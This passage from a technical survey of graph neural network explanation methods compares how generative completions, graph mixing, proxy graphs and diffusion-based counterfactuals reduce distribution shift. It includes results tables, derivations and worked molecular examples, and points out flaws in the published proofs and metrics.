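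| Random | 0.013 | 0.794 | 0.040 | 1.325 | 14.8 | 0.060 |
| VGAE | 0.031 | 0.754 | −0.203 | 1.501 | 13.6 | 0.078 |
| ARGVA | 0.061 | 0.726 | 0.058 | 1.306 | 7.0 | 0.079 |
| CVGAE | 0.165 | 0.598 | 0.144 | 0.910 | 21.8 | 0.057 |

The CVGAE is best in every column. (The ARGVA validity figure on TR3 conflicts with the score of 0.392 printed beside it, which would give −0.046.) The ordinary VGAE made matters worse on MNIST superpixels, where completing the true digit lowered the digit's score from 0.408 to 0.205. A generative model improves on deletion only if its completions are good enough.

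If the GNN is certain about every full graph and its average output on the completions is spread evenly over the ten classes, the prediction error is $0.9^2+9\times0.1^2=0.90$, almost exactly the CVGAE's 0.910 on MNIST superpixels. The other generators' errors of 1.3 and above are possible only if the average outputs concentrate on wrong classes. So on this dataset the CVGAE mainly replaced confident mistakes with uncertainty, which is appropriate when a random subgraph reveals little about the digit.

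But a generator that copied the complement from the full graph would also have an error of zero, even if the subgraph contained no evidence. A low error is therefore a good sign only if the encoder has no access to the complement.

Graph-SST2 has no ground-truth explanations, so Wu and colleagues measured validity differently there. They fitted a mixture of Gaussians to the GNN's representations of the training graphs and measured how likely other graphs were under it. Full graphs had an average log-likelihood of 35.3 and random subgraphs 24.0. Completing the subgraphs with the CVGAE raised their average to 45.8. Completions that matched real reviews should score about 35, so the CVGAE is the furthest off of the four methods. Random edges reached 38.8 and the ordinary VGAE 37.6. The CVGAE's completions may be more typical and less varied than real reviews. Its prediction error, 0.057, is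 also only slightly lower than the 0.060 from random edges.

Removing the discriminator's slope penalty from the training objective lowered validity from 0.165 to 0.035 on TR3, from 0.144 to 0.078 on MNIST superpixels and from 21.8 to 11.3 on Graph-SST2. Removing the contrastive loss lowered it to 0.068 on TR3 and 0.038 on MNIST superpixels, but only to 21.4 on Graph-SST2.

On the two datasets with known motifs or digits, well over half of the improvement depends on a loss meant to make the generator class-aware. The generator may have to learn what houses and cycles look like before it can generate plausible surroundings for one. Alternatively, the completions may contain extra evidence for the class, which would raise the true motif's score just as effectively. An evaluator could distinguish these possibilities by completing subgraphs that lack the motif and checking whether the GNN still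 predicts the original class.

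## Completions used to train the explainer

DSE scores an explanation after an explainer has chosen it. Most explainers choose edges by running the GNN on graphs with missing or weakened parts, so deletion may already have distorted the choice. MixupExplainer, RegExplainer and ProxyExplainer therefore use completions while training the explainer. At each step they surround the current candidate explanation with other content, run the GNN on the result and adjust the explainer. If the explainer is a single network for all graphs, like PGExplainer, it can then explain a new molecule without completions.

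### The graph information bottleneck

The three methods share an objective called the graph information bottleneck. For a graph $G$ with label $Y$, the explainer looks for the subgraph $G'$ that minimises

$$I(G,G')-\alpha\,I(G',Y)$$

where the mutual information $I$ measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The first term keeps the explanation small, and the second makes it informative about the label. Since $I(G',Y)=H(Y)-H(Y\mid G')$ and the overall uncertainty $H(Y)$ does not depend on the explanation, this amounts to minimising $I(G,G')+\alpha H(Y\mid G')$.

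Nobody can compute $H(Y\mid G')$ directly for real graphs. GNNExplainer and PGExplainer in effect replace it with the cross-entropy between the label and $f(G')$, the GNN's output for the candidate alone, and this replacement introduces the distribution shift.

*MixupExplainer* combines the explanation $G'$ with a second graph $G^\Delta$ that carries no further information about the label $Y$ once $G'$ is known, so $I(G^\Delta,Y\mid G')=0$ and therefore $H(Y\mid G')=H(Y\mid G',G^\Delta)$. This leaves the objective unchanged but lets the explainer estimate it from $f(G'+G^\Delta)$ and choose a $G^\Delta$ that makes the combined graph look normal. With an empty $G^\Delta$, the method reduces to deletion.

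This equality concerns the label, but the GNN's output can still vary with $G^\Delta$. In the earlier example, a nitro group scored 0.92 on a ring and 0.70 on a chain, although both might have the same label.

### Attaching another graph's complement

MixupExplainer takes $G^\Delta$ from another graph in the dataset. To explain graph $a$, each training step does the following:

1. Pick another graph $b$ at random, ignoring its label.
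2. Run the explainer on both graphs to get edge weights $M_a$ and $M_b$.
3. Put the nodes of both graphs side by side and add $\eta$ random edges between them.
4. Keep the explanation of $a$ and the complement of $b$, using the weights below.
5. Run the GNN on the mixed graph, compare its output with the label of $a$, and update the explainer.

With $A_b$ for the adjacency matrix of $b$ and $M_c$ for the random weights of the connecting edges, the mixed graph has the edge weights

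$$M^{\text{mix}}=\begin{bmatrix}\lambda M_a & M_c\\ M_c^\top & A_b-\lambda M_b\end{bmatrix}$$

By default $\lambda=1$, which keeps the explanation of $a$ at full strength and removes that of $b$. The mixing takes time proportional to the number of edges in the two graphs and doesn't require training a generator.

Suppose $a$ is the nitro molecule and $b$ is a chain of six carbons with an amino group at one end. Not counting hydrogens, $b$ has seven atoms and six bonds. A perfect explainer would select the two nitrogen–oxygen bonds in $a$ and the carbon–nitrogen bond in $b$. The mixed graph would then have two nitrogen–oxygen bonds, five carbon–carbon bonds and one random connecting bond.

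It also has 16 atoms, because the published pseudocode joins the full node lists and removes only edges. The six ring carbons and the amino nitrogen stay in the graph, mostly without bonds, and still contribute to the GNN's readout. If the connecting bond is equally likely to join any atom of $a$ to any atom of $b$, it attaches the nitro group's nitrogen to the chain with probability $1/9\times6/7$, or about 10%. Two thirds of the time it starts from one of the old ring carbons and leaves the nitro group unattached.

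### The independence assumption

*MixupExplainer* nevertheless offers a proof that mixed graphs are at least as close to the original distribution as bare explanations are:

$$\mathrm{KL}(G,G^*)\ge\mathrm{KL}(G,G^{\text{mix}})$$

Here $G^*$ is the correct explanation. The proof divides every graph into an explanatory part and a remainder and assumes the two are independent. Under that assumption, replacing one remainder with another leaves the distribution unchanged, so the right-hand side is zero. *RegExplainer* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) extended the method to GNNs that predict numbers, and an earlier version of the paper uses essentially the same proof.

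Molecules violate the assumption. In the earlier example, pairing nitro groups with random partners would put 60% of them on chains, instead of the actual 20%. The mixed graphs would therefore give the marginal average of 0.79 instead of the conditional average of 0.88.

Independent sampling fails in a more basic way on naphthalene, because it ignores that the molecule's two parts have to fit together. Naphthalene consists of two six-carbon rings that share a bond, which gives it ten carbons and eleven carbon–carbon bonds. If the explanation is one of the rings, the complement is a path of five bonds between the two shared atoms. A chain from another molecule, attached by one random bond, cannot close the second ring.

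The proof also leaves out the connecting edges and the unbonded atoms, and it assumes that the explainer has already found the right subgraphs. The explainer has not yet found them during training, so the supposed complement of $b$ may still contain $b$'s motif.

The two assumptions that the method needs can conflict. Drawing $G^\Delta$ independently guarantees that it carries no extra information about $a$'s label, but it also produces unrealistic combinations if explanations and complements depend on each other in real graphs.

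### How well mixing works

*MixupExplainer* tested mixing with GNNExplainer and PGExplainer on six datasets. In the first four, the task is to classify nodes, so the graph being explained is a node's neighbourhood. The table gives the average AUC over ten runs.

| | GNNExplainer | With mixing | PGExplainer | With mixing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BA-Shapes | 0.884 | 0.890 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| BA-Community | 0.682 | 0.788 | 0.829 | 0.955 |
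| Tree-Circles | 0.683 | 0.690 | 0.762 | 0.774 |
| Tree-Grid | 0.379 | 0.501 | 0.679 | 0.712 |
| BA-2motifs | 0.660 | 0.869 | 0.679 | 0.920 |
| MUTAG | 0.539 | 0.612 | 0.843 | 0.871 |

The largest gains are on BA-2motifs, where the independence assumption nearly holds because the dataset attaches its motifs to random base graphs. On MUTAG, the gain for PGExplainer is 0.028, less than its standard error of about 0.036. GNNExplainer's 32% improvement on Tree-Grid only brings it to chance level. RG-Explainer, which builds explanations with reinforcement learning and uses no completions, scored 0.927 on Tree-Grid and 0.873 on MUTAG.

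The best value of $\lambda$ is hard to reconcile with the method's rationale. On BA-2motifs with PGExplainer, every value from 0.05 to 1 beat the baseline, and AUC peaked at $\lambda=0.1$. At 0.1, the edges in graph $a$'s explanation have weights of at most 0.1, while every edge of its partner, graph $b$, including those in $b$'s motif, has a weight of at least 0.9. The GNN's input is therefore graph $b$ almost intact, with $a$'s explanation added at low weight, so the improvement cannot come from giving that explanation a realistic background. The small weights may instead act as mild perturbations of an otherwise ordinary graph, but the experiments do not test this. A single connecting edge ($\eta=1$) worked best.

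*MixupExplainer* also compared the GNN's internal vectors for the original and mixed graphs. On BA-2motifs, their average cosine similarity was 0.901, against 0.579 for bare ground-truth explanations. On MUTAG, it was 0.852 against 0.775. But this comparison measures how closely each mixed graph resembles the graph it came from, rather than how realistic it is. An exact copy of the original would score 1, while a different real molecule could score much lower.

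### Choosing a partner for regression

When a GNN predicts a number instead of a class, even a small shift in its output changes the prediction. Zhang and colleagues measured this effect on four datasets. In one, the GNN predicts how many motifs a graph contains. Its root-mean-square error (RMSE) on full graphs was 2.06, but its outputs for bare explanations differed from those for full graphs by 7.22.

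RegExplainer mixes graphs in the same way but selects the partner. It draws two graphs at random and compares their GNN vectors with that of the original. The more similar graph becomes the positive neighbour $G^+$ and the other the negative neighbour $G^-$. RegExplainer then attaches the explanation to the complement of each, giving two mixed graphs. With $h$ for the GNN's vector of a graph, the loss is

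$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{size}}+\alpha\,\mathcal L_{\text{NCE}}+\beta\,\big(f(G)-f(G^{\text{mix}+})\big)^2$$

$$\mathcal L_{\text{NCE}}=-\log\frac{\exp(h_{\text{mix}+}^\top h)}{\exp(h_{\text{mix}+}^\top h_+)+\exp(h_{\text{mix}-}^\top h_-)}$$

The contrastive loss $\mathcal L_{\text{NCE}}$ pulls the vector of the positive mixed graph towards that of the original, and the squared error does the same for the predicted number. (The paper prints a minus sign in front of $\alpha$, which would push the vectors apart and is presumably a slip.)

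The table shows how far the GNN's output for the bare explanation, and then for the mixed graph, differs from its output for the full graph. It also gives the AUC of three explainers. RegExplainer's results are with PGExplainer as its base.

| | RMSE, bare → mixed | PGExplainer | MixupExplainer | RegExplainer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of values on a motif | 1,427 → 393 | 0.470 | 0.471 | 0.758 |
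| Number of motifs | 7.22 → 2.73 | 0.798 | 0.868 | 0.989 |
| Number of triangles | 12.40 → 8.22 | 0.511 | 0.663 | 0.739 |
| Crippen (real molecules) | 1.17 → 0.68 | 0.448 | 0.499 | 0.553 |

RegExplainer has the highest AUC on all four datasets, and removing the mixing, the contrastive loss or the squared error lowered its AUC on each. But its AUC is barely above chance on the only dataset of real molecules, and on the first dataset it had a standard deviation of 0.177 across runs.

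Part of the reduction in prediction error may also come from the partner graph. Suppose the original graph has 10 triangles, the two random graphs have 9 and 2, and the GNN's vectors reflect these counts. RegExplainer picks the graph with 9 as the partner. If the explainer marks no edges in either graph, the mixed graph contains only the partner's 9 triangles, so the prediction is off by only about 1 even though the explanation is empty.

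### Averaging over proxy graphs

ProxyExplainer, by Chen and colleagues, drops the random partner because of the independence assumption. It uses a VGAE to alter the complement of the graph under explanation. The result, called a proxy graph and written $\tilde G$, should both resemble the training graphs and preserve the information in the explanation.

The derivation starts from the probability of the label given the explanation, which Chen and colleagues write as

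$$P(Y\mid G')=\mathbb E_{\tilde G\sim P_G}\big[P(Y\mid\tilde G)\,P(\tilde G\mid G')\big]$$

where $P_G$ is the distribution of training graphs. This weights each proxy by probability twice. The expectation already weights it by how common it is in the dataset, and the formula then multiplies by its probability given the explanation. If $G'$ tells us nothing more about the label once we know the proxy, the correct average is

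$$P(Y\mid G')=\sum_{\tilde G}P(Y\mid\tilde G)\,P(\tilde G\mid G')=\mathbb E_{\tilde G\sim P(\cdot\mid G')}\big[P(Y\mid\tilde G)\big]$$

Sampling from $P_G$ would be legitimate only if the formula also divided each term by $P_G(\tilde G)$.

The nitro group illustrates the difference. Suppose there are only two possible proxies, a nitro group on a ring and a nitro group on a chain, which make up 8% and 2% of the dataset. Given a nitro group, their probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2. The correct average is 0.88, as before. The printed formula gives $0.08\times0.8\times0.92+0.02\times0.2\times0.70=0.062$ for "mutagenic" and 0.006 for "not mutagenic", which do not add up to 1. Rescaling them to add up to 1 gives 0.91 for "mutagenic", which is still wrong because the more common proxy, the nitro group on a ring, gets too much weight.

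The error does not affect the final method. Chen and colleagues replace the unknown $P(\tilde G\mid G')$ with a learned generator $Q_\phi(\tilde G\mid G')$ and say that they also approximate $P_G$ by the same generator. Taken literally, this would leave an extra factor of $Q_\phi$ inside the expectation. But the formula they then use is the plain average over the generator's samples, $\mathbb E_{\tilde G\sim Q_\phi(\cdot\mid G')}[P(Y\mid\tilde G)]$, which is correct if the generator matches the true conditional distribution. DSE computes the same average, with the GNN's output in place of $P(Y\mid\tilde G)$.

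### Two constraints and two levels

Chen and colleagues impose two constraints on the generator:

$$Q_\phi(\tilde G\mid G')\approx P_G,\qquad H(Y\mid\tilde G)\approx H(Y\mid G')$$

The first is meant to keep proxies in distribution, but it matches them to the wrong distribution. If the generator reproduced the whole dataset's distribution for every explanation, its output would not depend on the explanation, and all candidate explanations would get the same score. If the explanation is a nitro group, for example, the proxies should follow the distribution of real molecules that contain one. Only the mixture of proxies over all explanations should resemble $P_G$.

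The second constraint prevents this collapse by requiring the proxy to be as informative about the label as the explanation is. However, the predicted label can still flip, because a generator that changed every output of 0.92 to 0.08 and vice versa would leave the uncertainty unchanged.

Together with the information bottleneck, the constraints give a two-level problem. The outer level chooses explanations, and the inner level finds the best generator for them:

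$$\min_{G'}\;I(G,G')-\alpha\,\mathbb E\Big[\log\mathbb E_{\tilde G\sim Q_{\phi^*}(\cdot\mid G')}P(Y\mid\tilde G)\Big]$$

$$\phi^*=\arg\min_\phi\mathrm{KL}\big(Q_\phi(\tilde G\mid G'),P_G\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad H(Y\mid\tilde G)\approx H(Y\mid G')$$

For the outer level, Chen and colleagues replace $I(G,G')$ with an upper bound. If the explainer keeps edge $e$ with probability $p_e$, the penalty is, up to a constant,

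$$\sum_{e}\Big[p_e\ln(p_e/r)+q_e\ln\big(q_e/(1-r)\big)\Big],\qquad q_e=1-p_e$$

where $r$ is a preset rate. An edge with $p_e=r$ costs nothing. With $r=0.1$, keeping an edge with probability 0.9 costs 1.76, so the explainer needs a good reason to do so. With $r=0.5$ it costs 0.37, and so does keeping the edge with probability 0.1. In that case the penalty discourages certainty and has no preference for small explanations.

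The method does not enforce the second inner constraint with a loss, because estimating $H(Y\mid G')$ would require running the GNN on the bare explanation. Instead, it relies on building the proxy by combining the explanation with a perturbed complement. The reasoning is that if the explanation contains the label information, changing the rest of the graph is unlikely to change the prediction.

### Two auto-encoders trained in turn

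The explainer samples a soft weight for each edge, much as PGExplainer does. These weights form the explanation's adjacency matrix $A'$, and the complement has the adjacency matrix $A^\Delta=A-A'$. An edge with a weight of 0.7 in the explanation has a weight of 0.3 in the complement.

An ordinary auto-encoder rebuilds the explanation, while a VGAE rebuilds the complement with added noise:

$$Z'=\mathrm{Enc}_1(A',X),\qquad \tilde A'=\mathrm{Dec}(Z')$$

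$$Z^\Delta\sim\mathcal N\big(\mathrm{Enc}_1(A^\Delta,X),\,\mathrm{diag}(\mathrm{Enc}_2(A^\Delta,X))^2\big),\qquad \tilde A^\Delta=\mathrm{Dec}(Z^\Delta)$$

The proxy's adjacency matrix is the sum $\tilde A=\tilde A'+\tilde A^\Delta$. Under these formulas, entries of the sum can exceed 1, although the loss treats them as probabilities. The explanation can also change, because the decoder reconstructs it instead of copying it. The atoms and their features stay the same.

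The generator's loss has two parts, $\mathcal L_{\text{dist}}+\lambda\mathcal L_{\text{KL}}$. The KL term is the usual one for a VGAE. With $E$ for the pairs of nodes that share an edge in the original graph, $\bar E$ for those that do not, and $\tilde p_{uv}$ for the proxy's edge probabilities, the other part is

$$\mathcal L_{\text{dist}}=-\frac{\beta}{|E|}\sum_{(u,v)\in E}\log\tilde p_{uv}-\frac{1}{|\bar E|}\sum_{(u,v)\in\bar E}\log(1-\tilde p_{uv})$$

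(The paper omits the minus signs.) Averaging the two groups separately stops the absent edges from dominating. In the nitro molecule, for example, 9 pairs of atoms share a bond and 27 do not.

This loss compares each proxy only with the graph it came from, although Chen and colleagues call it a distribution loss. A generator that copied every original would therefore have the lowest possible loss.

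In the pseudocode, training alternates between the two networks. It updates the generator on every graph in every epoch, but the explainer only in every $M$-th epoch, with $M$ chosen by grid search. It draws a single proxy at a time for each graph, which changes the objective slightly by replacing the logarithm of the average with the average of the logarithms. If half the proxies give 0.92 and half give 0.30, the loss based on their mean is 0.49, while the average loss over single draws is 0.64. Occasional bad proxies therefore affect the loss more than they would under the derived objective.

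### A wrong explanation with the motif still in place

The argument for perturbing the complement depends on the explanation already being right. Suppose the explainer wrongly picks two ring bonds in the nitro molecule. The nitro group is then in the complement, which the VGAE learns to rebuild as accurately as the noise allows. If it puts both nitrogen–oxygen bonds back, the GNN again returns 0.92, and the loss does not push the explainer to choose different bonds.

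How much the explainer learns depends on how often the VGAE fails. Suppose the VGAE restores each of the two bonds independently, the GNN outputs 0.92 if both are present and 0.30 otherwise, and the auto-encoder reproduces a chosen explanation perfectly.

| Chance of restoring each bond | Both restored | Average loss if the explainer picks ring bonds | Loss if it picks the nitro group |
|---|---|---|---|
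| 0.70 | 49% | 0.65 | 0.08 |
| 0.95 | 90% | 0.19 | 0.08 |
| 1.00 | 100% | 0.08 | 0.08 |

The explainer's training signal comes from the difference between the two branches. Edges in the explanation go through an auto-encoder without noise, and edges in the complement go through one with noise, so moving an important edge into the explanation protects it from the noise. The explainer can learn the correct explanation this way only because the VGAE damages the complement. If the generator reconstructed every graph perfectly, it would satisfy the distribution loss, but the explainer would get no training signal.

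Two of Chen and colleagues' results fit this account. Removing the KL term, which limits how precisely the VGAE can store the complement, lowered the AUC. When they varied the term's weight $\lambda$ from 0.01 to 1 on four datasets, they reported a consistent advantage over MixupExplainer only at 0.25 and above. Neither result proves that copying was the cause, because the KL term also affects how realistic the proxies are. A direct test would give the explainer random subgraphs and check how often the proxies recover the original prediction.

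MixupExplainer is less prone to this problem because the complement comes from another graph. If the explainer misses the motif in both graphs, the partner supplies its own motif, which is correct only if both graphs belong to the same class. With two equally common classes, half of the partners would point to the wrong class and raise the loss. Random partners therefore make it harder for a bad explanation to get a low loss, although they produce less realistic molecules.

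### Accuracy of ProxyExplainer

Chen and colleagues compared explainers on a three-layer GCN. The table gives the average AUC over ten runs, with the standard deviation in brackets. In the two carbonyl datasets, a molecule's class depends on whether a carbonyl group occurs together with an alkane or with fluoride. BA-3motifs adds a grid to the house and cycle of BA-2motifs.

| | PGExplainer | MixupExplainer | ProxyExplainer |
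|---|---|---|---|
| MUTAG (4,337 molecules) | 0.832 (0.032) | 0.863 (0.103) | 0.977 (0.009) |
| Benzene | 0.793 (0.054) | 0.611 (0.032) | 0.845 (0.036) |
| Alkane and carbonyl | 0.660 (0.036) | 0.811 (0.006) | 0.934 (0.005) |
| Fluoride and carbonyl | 0.702 (0.018) | 0.706 (0.013) | 0.758 (0.068) |
| BA-2motifs | 0.734 (0.117) | 0.906 (0.059) | 0.935 (0.008) |
| BA-3motifs | 0.796 (0.010) | 0.859 (0.019) | 0.960 (0.008) |

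ProxyExplainer ranks first on every dataset. Its lead over the next best method is large on MUTAG, the alkane data and BA-3motifs, but on BA-2motifs the lead is 0.029, only about one and a half standard errors. Chen and colleagues also explained a GIN on four of the datasets, excluding MUTAG and Benzene, and ProxyExplainer again ranked first, by 2.9% to 45.9%.

On Benzene, mixing in other graphs did worse than plain deletion, with an AUC of 0.611 against 0.793. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the independence assumption, and naphthalene shows how a benzene ring and its surroundings can depend on each other. Another possible cause is that a partner molecule may contain several benzene rings. If the explainer misses one, the mixed graph contains benzene regardless of the explanation. The alkane data also consist of real molecules, and there mixing raised the AUC from 0.660 to 0.811, so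 dependence between the parts does not always make the method fail.

An AUC of 0.977 is also less decisive than it looks. In a molecule with 2 true bonds and 29 others, it would mean that an average of about 0.7 false bonds rank above each true one. Average precision, which penalizes false edges near the top of the ranking more heavily, was 0.756 for ProxyExplainer on MUTAG, 0.647 for MixupExplainer and 0.611 for PGExplainer. The methods rank in the same order as they do by AUC, but the top score is further from perfect.

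Agreement with chemists is also only indirect evidence of faithfulness. The GCN classified just 80% of the MUTAG test molecules correctly, so it had not fully learned the chemistry. Chen and colleagues therefore added a version of fidelity that Zheng and colleagues designed to reduce the distribution shift. Under this measure, fidelity minus (lower is better) on MUTAG was 0.145 for ProxyExplainer, 0.146 for MixupExplainer and 0.148 for PGExplainer. Fidelity plus (higher is better) was 0.040, 0.037 and 0.034 for the same three methods. ProxyExplainer leads on both, but by much less than it does in AUC.

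### Are the proxies realistic?

Chen and colleagues used MMD to measure how realistic the proxies were. They compared node degrees, clustering (which reflects how often a node's neighbours are themselves neighbours) and the spectrum (a set of numbers computed from the graph's matrix that reflects its overall shape). Each row gives the distances from the original graphs to the ground-truth explanations, PGExplainer's explanations and the proxies.

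| | Ground truth | PGExplainer | Proxies |
|---|---|---|---|
| MUTAG: degree | 0.614 | 0.468 | 0.123 |
| MUTAG: clustering | 0.003 | 0.003 | 0.009 |
| MUTAG: spectrum | 0.414 | 0.341 | 0.186 |
| Benzene: degree | 0.843 | 0.393 | 0.236 |
| Benzene: clustering | 0.009 | 0.002 | 0.004 |
| Benzene: spectrum | 0.295 | 0.163 | 0.101 |
| Alkane: degree | 0.872 | 0.665 | 0.177 |
| Alkane: clustering | 0.011 | 0.011 | 0.011 |
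| Alkane: spectrum | 0.596 | 0.447 | 0.049 |

The proxies are much closer to real molecules in degree and spectrum than bare explanations are. The match in clustering improves less consistently and gets worse on MUTAG, though all the clustering values are small.

These distances have no natural scale, and the comparison lacks two useful reference points. The distance between two random halves of the real dataset would show how low a realistic set of graphs should score. The distance for MixupExplainer's graphs would show whether a trained generator produces more realistic graphs than random partners do. A low value also cannot rule out the leak described above, because copies of the original graphs would have an MMD of zero.

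Results for the GNN's internal vectors are less uniform. Cosine similarity to the original graph's vectors rose from 0.883 for ground-truth explanations to 0.985 for proxies on MUTAG, and from 0.571 to 0.916 on BA-2motifs. On the fluoride data it rose only from 0.904 to 0.908. ProxyExplainer also has its lowest AUC on that dataset, but six datasets are too few to establish a pattern.

Removing the VGAE branch, the KL term or the distribution loss lowered the AUC on both MUTAG and BA-2motifs, and the AUC fell especially far on MUTAG without the distribution loss. Each part of the generator therefore matters, but these ablations do not separate the benefit of realistic surroundings from the benefit of protecting the explanation while adding noise to everything else. Keeping the noise but replacing the VGAE with random edge changes would help to separate the two.

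Chen, Ni and colleagues later adapted the GNN to soft masks instead of generating the complement. They treat MixupExplainer and ProxyExplainer as two more explainers to run on their substitute network.

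## Redrawing the whole graph with diffusion models

D4Explainer and ICExplainer let a diffusion model redraw any edge of the input and look for a realistic graph that the GNN puts in a different class. The result is a counterfactual graph, which shows how the input could change to alter the prediction. This differs in purpose from a completion such as ProxyExplainer's, which rebuilds the graph around a candidate explanation.

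A completion of the nitro molecule keeps the nitro group and replaces the ring. If the GNN predicts "mutagenic" for most completions, the group is enough to produce that prediction. A counterfactual graph differs from the original as little as possible while changing the prediction to "not mutagenic", for instance by detaching the nitro group. The counterfactual explanation is the difference between the two graphs.

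A completion generator also should not be given the original complement, because it could copy evidence from it, whereas a counterfactual generator needs the whole input, since its output should differ from the input as little as possible.

### Random flips and a denoising network

Haefeli, Perraudin and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Graphs Benefit From Discrete State Spaces*, replaced the usual Gaussian noise with random edge flips, so every noisy version is still a graph with whole edges. At step $t$, each pair of nodes switches between "no edge" and "edge" with probability $\beta_t$. The probability that a pair differs from its original state after $t$ steps is

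$$\bar\beta_t=\tfrac12\Big(1-\prod_{i=1}^{t}(1-2\beta_i)\Big)$$

The nitro group and the carbon next to it contain four atoms, listed here in the order carbon, nitrogen, oxygen, oxygen. If each of the six pairs flips with probability 0.1 per step, each differs from the original with probability 0.18 after two steps. In the example below, the carbon–nitrogen bond has disappeared and a false carbon–oxygen bond has appeared.

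$$A_0=\begin{bmatrix}0&1&0&0\\1&0&1&1\\0&1&0&0\\0&1&0&0\end{bmatrix}\;\longrightarrow\;A_2=\begin{bmatrix}0&0&1&0\\0&0&1&1\\1&1&0&0\\0&1&0&0\end{bmatrix}$$

A denoising network takes the noisy matrix and the noise level, and predicts the probability that each pair of nodes shared an edge in the original graph. If it assigns a probability of 0.7 to the missing carbon–nitrogen bond and 0.2 to the false carbon–oxygen bond, these two pairs add $-\log0.7-\log0.8=0.58$ to the training loss.

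To generate a new graph, the sampler starts from pure noise, in which every pair of nodes has an even chance of an edge. The network predicts the probability of each edge in the clean graph, and the sampler draws a graph from these probabilities and adds slightly less noise than before. These steps repeat, so later rounds can correct earlier mistakes. Haefeli and colleagues' model needed only 32 rounds, compared with 1,000 for earlier models with Gaussian noise, and its graphs were closer to real ones as measured by MMD.

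Even-odds noise works poorly for molecules, though. A molecule with 30 atoms and 31 bonds has 404 unbonded pairs, so flipping 10% of all pairs leaves about 28 true bonds and adds about 40 false ones. *DiGress* (Vignac, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2022) instead draws the noise from the frequencies of bond types in the training data, so even pure noise has roughly as many bonds as a molecule. It also adds noise to the atom types and distinguishes single, double and aromatic bonds.

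### Holding a subgraph fixed

DiGress can also complete a chosen subgraph. Vignac and colleagues preserve the subgraph by overwriting its atoms and bonds after every denoising step, while the network fills in the rest. An evaluator could use this to surround a nitro group with atoms that the original molecule didn't have, which DSE cannot do. The evaluator would still have to choose the number of atoms, but no evidence could leak from the complement because the generator never receives it.

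However, the fixed and generated parts may not fit together. DiGress samples each atom and bond separately at every step, so a fixed nitrogen atom could end up with one bond too many. *Generating Graphs for a Reason* (Teufel, Binz and Friederich, 2026) requests a type of motif instead of fixing a particular subgraph, but only 54% of its outputs on synthetic graphs had both the requested motif and property.

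### CLEAR

An earlier way to generate counterfactuals that can add edges as well as delete them uses an auto-encoder. In CLEAR, by Ma, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *CLEAR*, an encoder turns the input graph $G$ and the desired label $Y^*$ into a random vector, and a decoder turns that vector into a new graph $G^{CF}$. Training minimises

$$\mathbb E\big[d(G,G^{CF})+\alpha\,\ell\big(f(G^{CF}),Y^*\big)\big]+\mathrm{KL}$$

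where $d$ measures the distance from the input, $\ell$ penalises the wrong prediction and the KL term is the usual one for a variational auto-encoder. An additional variable, which the user has to supply, helps the model respect causal relations in the data. If a research team's collaborations affect its culture, for example, a counterfactual with more collaborations should also have a different culture.

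On a set of molecules with simulated labels, 98% of CLEAR's counterfactuals received the desired prediction, compared with 54% for CF-GNNExplainer, which only deletes edges. CLEAR also scored 0.95 for structural similarity, but this score is the share of adjacency entries that stay the same, and most entries are zeros. A molecule with 25 atoms and 27 bonds has 300 pairs of atoms, so a score of 0.95 allows 15 changed pairs, more than half the number of bonds. The loss does not compare the counterfactuals with the training graphs as a group, and Ma and colleagues leave closeness to the data distribution to future work.

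### D4Explainer

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *D4Explainer*, made resemblance to the training data an explicit goal. Their denoising network receives a noisy version of the input graph along with the original node features, and predicts a clean graph $\tilde G_0$. The loss is $\mathcal L_{\text{dist}}+\alpha\,\mathcal L_{\text{cf}}$, with

$$\mathcal L_{\text{dist}}=-\mathbb E\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(1-2\bar\beta_t+\frac1T\Big)\log p_\theta(G_0\mid G_t),\qquad \mathcal L_{\text{cf}}=-\mathbb E\log\big(1-f(\tilde G_0)_{\hat y}\big)$$

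The distribution loss decreases as the network restores more of the original graph $G_0$, while the counterfactual loss decreases as the probability of the original prediction $\hat y$ falls. For the nitro molecule, the counterfactual loss drops from 2.53 to 0.36 when that probability falls from 0.92 to 0.30. Because the two losses conflict, the network learns to restore most of the graph and change the few edges that the GNN's prediction depends on.

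The distribution loss, like ProxyExplainer's, compares each output only with the graph it came from. It keeps counterfactuals realistic by keeping them close to a real graph. The weight in brackets shrinks as noise grows, from $1+1/T$ with no noise to $1/T$ with pure noise, so it favours less noisy graphs. Haefeli and colleagues, who used the same weight earlier, describe it this way, but Chen, Wu and colleagues describe it as favouring the harder, noisier cases.

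To explain a prediction, D4Explainer adds noise to the input, runs its denoising network once and draws each edge separately from its predicted probability. It therefore skips the repeated rounds that let a diffusion model correct its mistakes. It also changes only which nodes are connected, so it can disconnect a nitro group but cannot turn a nitrogen into a carbon or a double bond into a single one.

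The ability to add edges matters most when the other class has a motif of its own. In a dataset of trees and cycles, D4Explainer could add edges to close a cycle, whereas CF-GNNExplainer had only removed edges from the tree.

Chen, Wu and colleagues measured the share of predictions that flip as the number of changed edges grows from 0 to 30% of the original edge count. The table gives the area under the resulting curve, where higher is better. BBBP and NCI1 are molecular datasets, and Cornell is a network of web pages.

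| | D4Explainer | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| BA-Shapes | 0.838 | 0.773 |
| Tree-Cycle | 0.917 | 0.812 |
| Tree-Grids | 0.905 | 0.672 |
| Cornell | 0.623 | 0.328 |
| BA-3Motif | 0.912 | 0.474 |
| Mutag (4,337 molecules) | 0.765 | 0.797 |
| BBBP | 0.781 | 0.623 |
| NCI1 | 0.737 | 0.715 |

D4Explainer's lead is largest on BA-3Motif, where properly changing the class requires building a different motif. On Mutag, CF-GNNExplainer did slightly better by only deleting edges, perhaps because cutting bonds is enough to destroy a nitro group. The MMD results are similar. D4Explainer's counterfactuals were closest to the test graphs on BA-3Motif, BBBP and NCI1, but on Mutag a gradient-based explainer that only removes edges was marginally closer (0.138 against 0.142, summed over three graph statistics).

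*Faithful, Sufficient and Understandable* (Bechtoldt and Bender, 2026) later found much lower flip rates for D4Explainer, whose reported flips were counted on graphs with fractional edges. When Bechtoldt and Bender rounded the edges to 0 or 1 and ran all methods against the same GCN, D4Explainer flipped only 13.8% of predictions on the large mutagenicity dataset, 29.0% on Benzene and none on a dataset of tweets. The choice of GNN also mattered, since D4Explainer flipped 29.6% of the mutagenicity predictions when it explained the classifier from its own paper, but some of its reported success probably came from the soft-mask error that also affects GNNExplainer.

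### Graphs that typify a class

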